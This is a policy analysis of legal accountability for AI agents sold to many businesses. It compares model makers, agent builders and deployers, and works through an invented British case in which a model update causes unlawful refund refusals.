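The accountable entity should ideally know what the agent is doing, be able to change it and stop it, and have enough money to meet its obligations. No company in the shopping chain clearly passes all four tests. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why knowledge is scattered. The model maker knows its model's limitations but not how others will use it. The companies that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable. The business that deploys the agent understands its own customers best but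 may never hear about flaws the others have found.

The model maker usually has the most money, and it can correct some faults in every agent that uses its model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data, which the model maker can prevent more reliably than each agent builder can alone. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, and a moderate share at most to users. But the survey was about AI's risks in general, and a regulator dealing with unlawful refund decisions has a narrower problem. The model maker does not see the shop's returns policy or the customer's delivery date. It can stop the agent only by cutting off the builder's access to the model, which would shut down the agent in all two hundred shops.

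*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for holding the agent builder responsible, based on how an agent works. The agent's software sends a request to the model, which returns text and suggested actions. The software then accepts the suggestions and activates the tools, which the paper says makes it a "clear focal point for ultimate responsibility" and a stand-in for its designer's intent. This slightly overstates how much the software determines, since an agent may carry out whatever the model suggests. But the builder chose to allow that, and could have added a check before suggested actions such as payments are carried out.

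The builder also wrote the agent's instructions, can update or switch off every copy it hosts, and can compare complaints from all its customers. Its weakness is that it may have very little money, even when many businesses depend on it. A start-up with twelve employees, for example, might have two hundred retailers relying on it.

Regulators have tended to hold the deployer responsible. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents also keeps organisations legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *From Logic Monopoly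 to Social Contract* (2026).

This approach has several advantages. Customers know which shop they bought from, and the shop profits from the sale, hears the complaints and can switch off its own copy of the agent in minutes. Reed and colleagues also think the business that a regulator already supervises should stay primarily responsible, because it governs the service in which the agent acts.

The comparison with an employee fails when the agent needs correcting. A manager can retrain a shop assistant, but a retailer may be able to change only a few of the agent's settings, and doing so wouldn't help the other 199 shops. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners think it is hard for deployers to oversee every agent and its decisions. And if a customer brings a personal agent to the shop on their phone, the person who put it to work is a private individual.

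The builder is therefore the best default choice of accountable entity for an agent sold to many businesses. A retailer that uses the agent should keep its duties under consumer law. It should also have to monitor its copy of the agent, stop it when necessary and tell the builder what went wrong. A retailer that builds its own agent would have both sets of duties. A model maker that sells a finished agent would count as its builder. If the builder has little money, the regulator could refuse to register the agent until the builder has insurance.

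Britain's cyber bill starts with the deployer instead. That approach suits a waterworks better than it would suit two hundred shops with the same faulty software.

### Moving responsibility as autonomy grows

Smakman, Soder and colleagues propose dividing liability between users and developers according to how independently the agent acts. Their five-level scale appears in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and most of the liability stays with the user. At level 5, it decides what to do and does it with minimal human involvement, so its developers bear more of the liability. The brief is inconsistent about level 3. Its summary says responsibility begins to move to developers there, but its main text says the user is still in charge.

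The proposal's main attraction is the incentive it gives developers. If they faced a stricter standard for level 5 agents, they might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that asks before spending the customer's money. Interface also warns against relieving users of all liability, because they might then deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. It would keep users responsible for choosing an agent sensibly and overseeing it.

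The scale would be more useful for dividing compensation than for deciding whom a regulator should contact. Interface treats the model maker and the agent builder as a single group of developers who would often be jointly responsible. This helps an injured customer, who can sue either, but the regulator still has to choose between them. Interface acknowledges that the levels are hard to measure, and they can also change suddenly. If a retailer's staff stop approving every refund and let the agent decide alone, the agent moves up the scale without any change to its code. It would be very confusing if the accountable entity changed at the same time.

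Under the British law that inspired the proposal, a car feature either passes the self-driving test or fails it. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) explains that the Law Commissions wanted a legal threshold, so they deliberately avoided the levels of automation that automotive engineers use. A law for agents could have a similar threshold for designation, such as the power to spend money or refuse a refund without a person's approval. Courts could still consider degrees of autonomy when they divide compensation.

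### Unlawful refusals on 1,200 accounts

In this invented British example, the shopping agent also handles returns. Shoppers can normally cancel an online order within 14 days of receiving it, even if they have only changed their minds. The retailer has instructed the agent to treat clearance items as final sale unless the law requires otherwise.

On 22 May 2028 the model maker releases a new version of its model, and the agent switches to it automatically. The old version followed the instruction correctly, but the new one ignores the words about the law and refuses refunds on all clearance coats. By 5 June the agent has unlawfully refused refunds on 1,200 accounts. The average refund would have been £60, so the customers are owed £72,000.

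At 10 a.m. that Monday, an employee of the retailer notices that three customers have complained about the same wrong answer. Under the imagined law, the agent builder is the accountable entity, and the retailer has four hours to tell the builder. The retailer does so at 1 p.m., which starts the builder's own time limits.

| Time | Duty | Borrowed from | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 June, 1 p.m. | The retailer tells the builder | The deployer's duty in the EU AI Act | One transcript |
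| Monday 5 June, 5 p.m. | The retailer, and then the builder, stops the agent from refusing refunds | The urgent safety restriction for medicines | A reasonable suspicion |
| Tuesday 6 June, 1 p.m. | The builder sends a first report | The 24-hour limit for American aircraft | The transcript and the agent's identity |
| Thursday 8 June, 1 p.m. | The builder reports how many customers are affected | The 72-hour report in Britain's cyber bill | Delivery dates, which the retailer holds |
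| Tuesday 20 June | The builder installs a tested correction | The compliance notice for self-driving cars | Past requests, and ideally what changed in the model |
| Tuesday 5 September | The builder reports whether the correction worked | The periodic safety report for medicines | The number of refund requests and wrongful refusals |

The duties on the first two days work well because they require little information. Nobody needs to know why the agent refused the refunds to stop it from refusing more. The retailer can send every proposed refusal to its staff while the agent keeps approving refunds and recommending coats. The builder can impose the same restriction in the other shops it supplies, much as an airworthiness directive covers aircraft that have not cracked yet.

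Counting the affected customers is harder. The agent's logs show 1,900 refusals since 22 May, but the builder can't tell which were unlawful, because some customers asked after their 14 days had ended and the delivery dates are in the retailer's records. The companies compare the logs with those records and find 1,200 unlawful refusals and 700 lawful ones. The builder then has to request the same records from 199 other shops, some of which may not reply by Thursday. The law would need to require deployers to supply this information quickly. They could send order numbers and dates without customers' names.

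Finding the cause may take longer still. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* warns that people may struggle to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund, and that a business whose agents are too opaque risks breaking consumer law. In this case, the builder can connect the refusals to the new model only if it recorded which version was running each day. The model maker knows what it changed but may regard the details as a trade secret, and even it might not be able to explain why the new version misreads that instruction.

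The builder can correct the agent without an explanation. The builder can use the broker's method and write a short conventional program that blocks any refusal within 14 days of delivery, whatever the model outputs. It can then test the program on the 1,900 past requests, where it should block 1,200 refusals and allow 700. This works because the rule depends on a date, which a computer can check far more easily than the truth of a sales message.

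The September report must include the total number of requests as well as the number of mistakes. Otherwise the regulator would have the same difficulty Texas officials had in judging Waymo's updates for school buses.

### Objections to naming one company

Reed and colleagues object that putting the full burden on one company makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The builder in the example could fairly point out that it did not train the model. The law can make this fairer by giving the builder rights as well as duties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, requires firms that outsource work to make sure their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues say this has encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. A start-up has much less bargaining power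 with a model maker than a bank has with its suppliers, so a law for agents should also require the model maker itself to disclose serious problems.

A company's lack of control is a good reason to reduce its fine, but not to excuse it from correcting the fault. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its results is responsible for them.

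Naming one company may lead the others to take less care. For a similar problem in civil liability, Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that people harmed by an agent they didn't choose to use should be able to claim against both the developer and the deployer, so that both have a reason to take care. The deployer's duty would grow with what the developer tells it, which gives developers a reason to share information. A regulatory scheme can follow the same principle by leaving the retailer's duties under consumer law in place.

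The named company may also prefer not to look for breaches. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence against the company, while minimal monitoring lets it plausibly claim ignorance. Evidence collected for one regulator can also prove a breach of another regulator's rules. The best answer is to impose a heavier penalty for a breach the company should have found than for one it reported. In the refund example, about 63% of the refusals were unlawful. Checking five random refusals against the delivery dates would have given a 99% chance of finding at least one unlawful refusal, so a builder's failure to notice any for two weeks would be hard to excuse.

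A business might also try to make a scapegoat of a subsidiary with no money or an employee with no power. The British requirement that a self-driving entity have good financial standing is a sensible protection against using a subsidiary this way. The law should not punish employees for harm they had no real ability to prevent. Giannini and Kwik approve of offences such as misleading a regulator, because these are much more closely linked to a person's own job than a crash years later.

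The CMA wants a human to check actively that an agent is making correct decisions. One shop had 1,900 refusals in two weeks, or about 136 a day. At three minutes each, checking them would take an employee almost seven hours a day, and nobody could do that for two hundred shops. A nominated individual should therefore answer for whether the company has a working system of checks and reports truthfully, not for every refund.

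Frequent updates are a more serious problem. An aircraft's approved design is a set of drawings, but an agent can behave differently whenever someone updates the model, edits the instructions or adds a tool. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. It says a provider's basic task is to list all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

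A regulator could approve that list instead of a particular version of the agent. The builder could then improve the agent's wording freely, but would need a new approval before letting the agent move money or reject job applicants. This rule would not have prevented the unlawful refusals, because the agent already had permission to refuse refunds. The builder should also have to run a standard set of tests before it accepts a new model. In one test, a customer could return a clearance coat on the tenth day.

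Freely downloadable models may have no continuing holder, because the model maker can go bankrupt or lose interest while thousands of people keep using its model. This matters less if a company builds an agent on such a model, because that company can be the accountable entity. The company also benefits because nobody else can suddenly change its copy of the model. But it may lack the skill or computing power to retrain a faulty model, and might have to replace it.

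Naming an accountable entity doesn't work when an anonymous person runs the agent. A regulator would then have to rely on the companies that handle the agent's payments or rent it servers, as with the ownerless agents that Leibo and colleagues describe.

The cost of compliance may also favour large companies. Interface notes that stricter liability might deter smaller firms, although it says conclusive evidence is limited. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises almost the opposite concern, that holding specialised agents to a higher legal standard than general ones might leave the specialised work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents would be less reliable.

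Both problems would be smaller if the duties, like the size of a bond, depended on what an agent can do. An agent that can refund up to £50 in one shop might need only a register entry, a log and a phone number that somebody answers, while one that makes credit decisions should also need outside audits. Small companies would still pay more per customer than large ones, but that is probably acceptable when a business lets software handle other people's money.

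### One company to contact, several to pay

The accountable entity must answer the regulator's questions and get the fault corrected, but it need not bear the whole cost. In the refund example, the retailer repays the £72,000 because it has the customers' money. It can then claim its losses, such as the extra staff time, from the agent builder. The builder can claim from the model maker if the model maker promised in their contract to warn of changes to how the model follows instructions. The customers get their refunds without waiting for the companies to settle these claims.

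*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests holding the developer responsible for the system's basic abilities and known failures, and the deployer for where it is used, who uses it and what safeguards it has. In one example, a chatbot fails to connect a message about a school shooting with later searches for a high school's map and local gun shops. Much of the responsibility moves from the model's developer to the designer of the chat interface, who had removed the chatbot's memory between messages and released it without safeguards. By similar reasoning, the agent builder should pay a large share of the cost of the refund fault because it let the agent switch to an untested model, and the retailer should pay little because its instruction was clear.

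Contracts divide costs fairly only if the companies have roughly equal bargaining power. A model maker's standard terms might limit its liability to one month's fees, perhaps £4,000, however much damage its update caused. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has complained that large developers pass liability on too easily. A legislature could forbid terms that stop the accountable entity from recovering the cost of another company's fault. It should also forbid the accountable entity from passing on a fine for hiding a breach, since the entity would otherwise lose nothing by hiding it.
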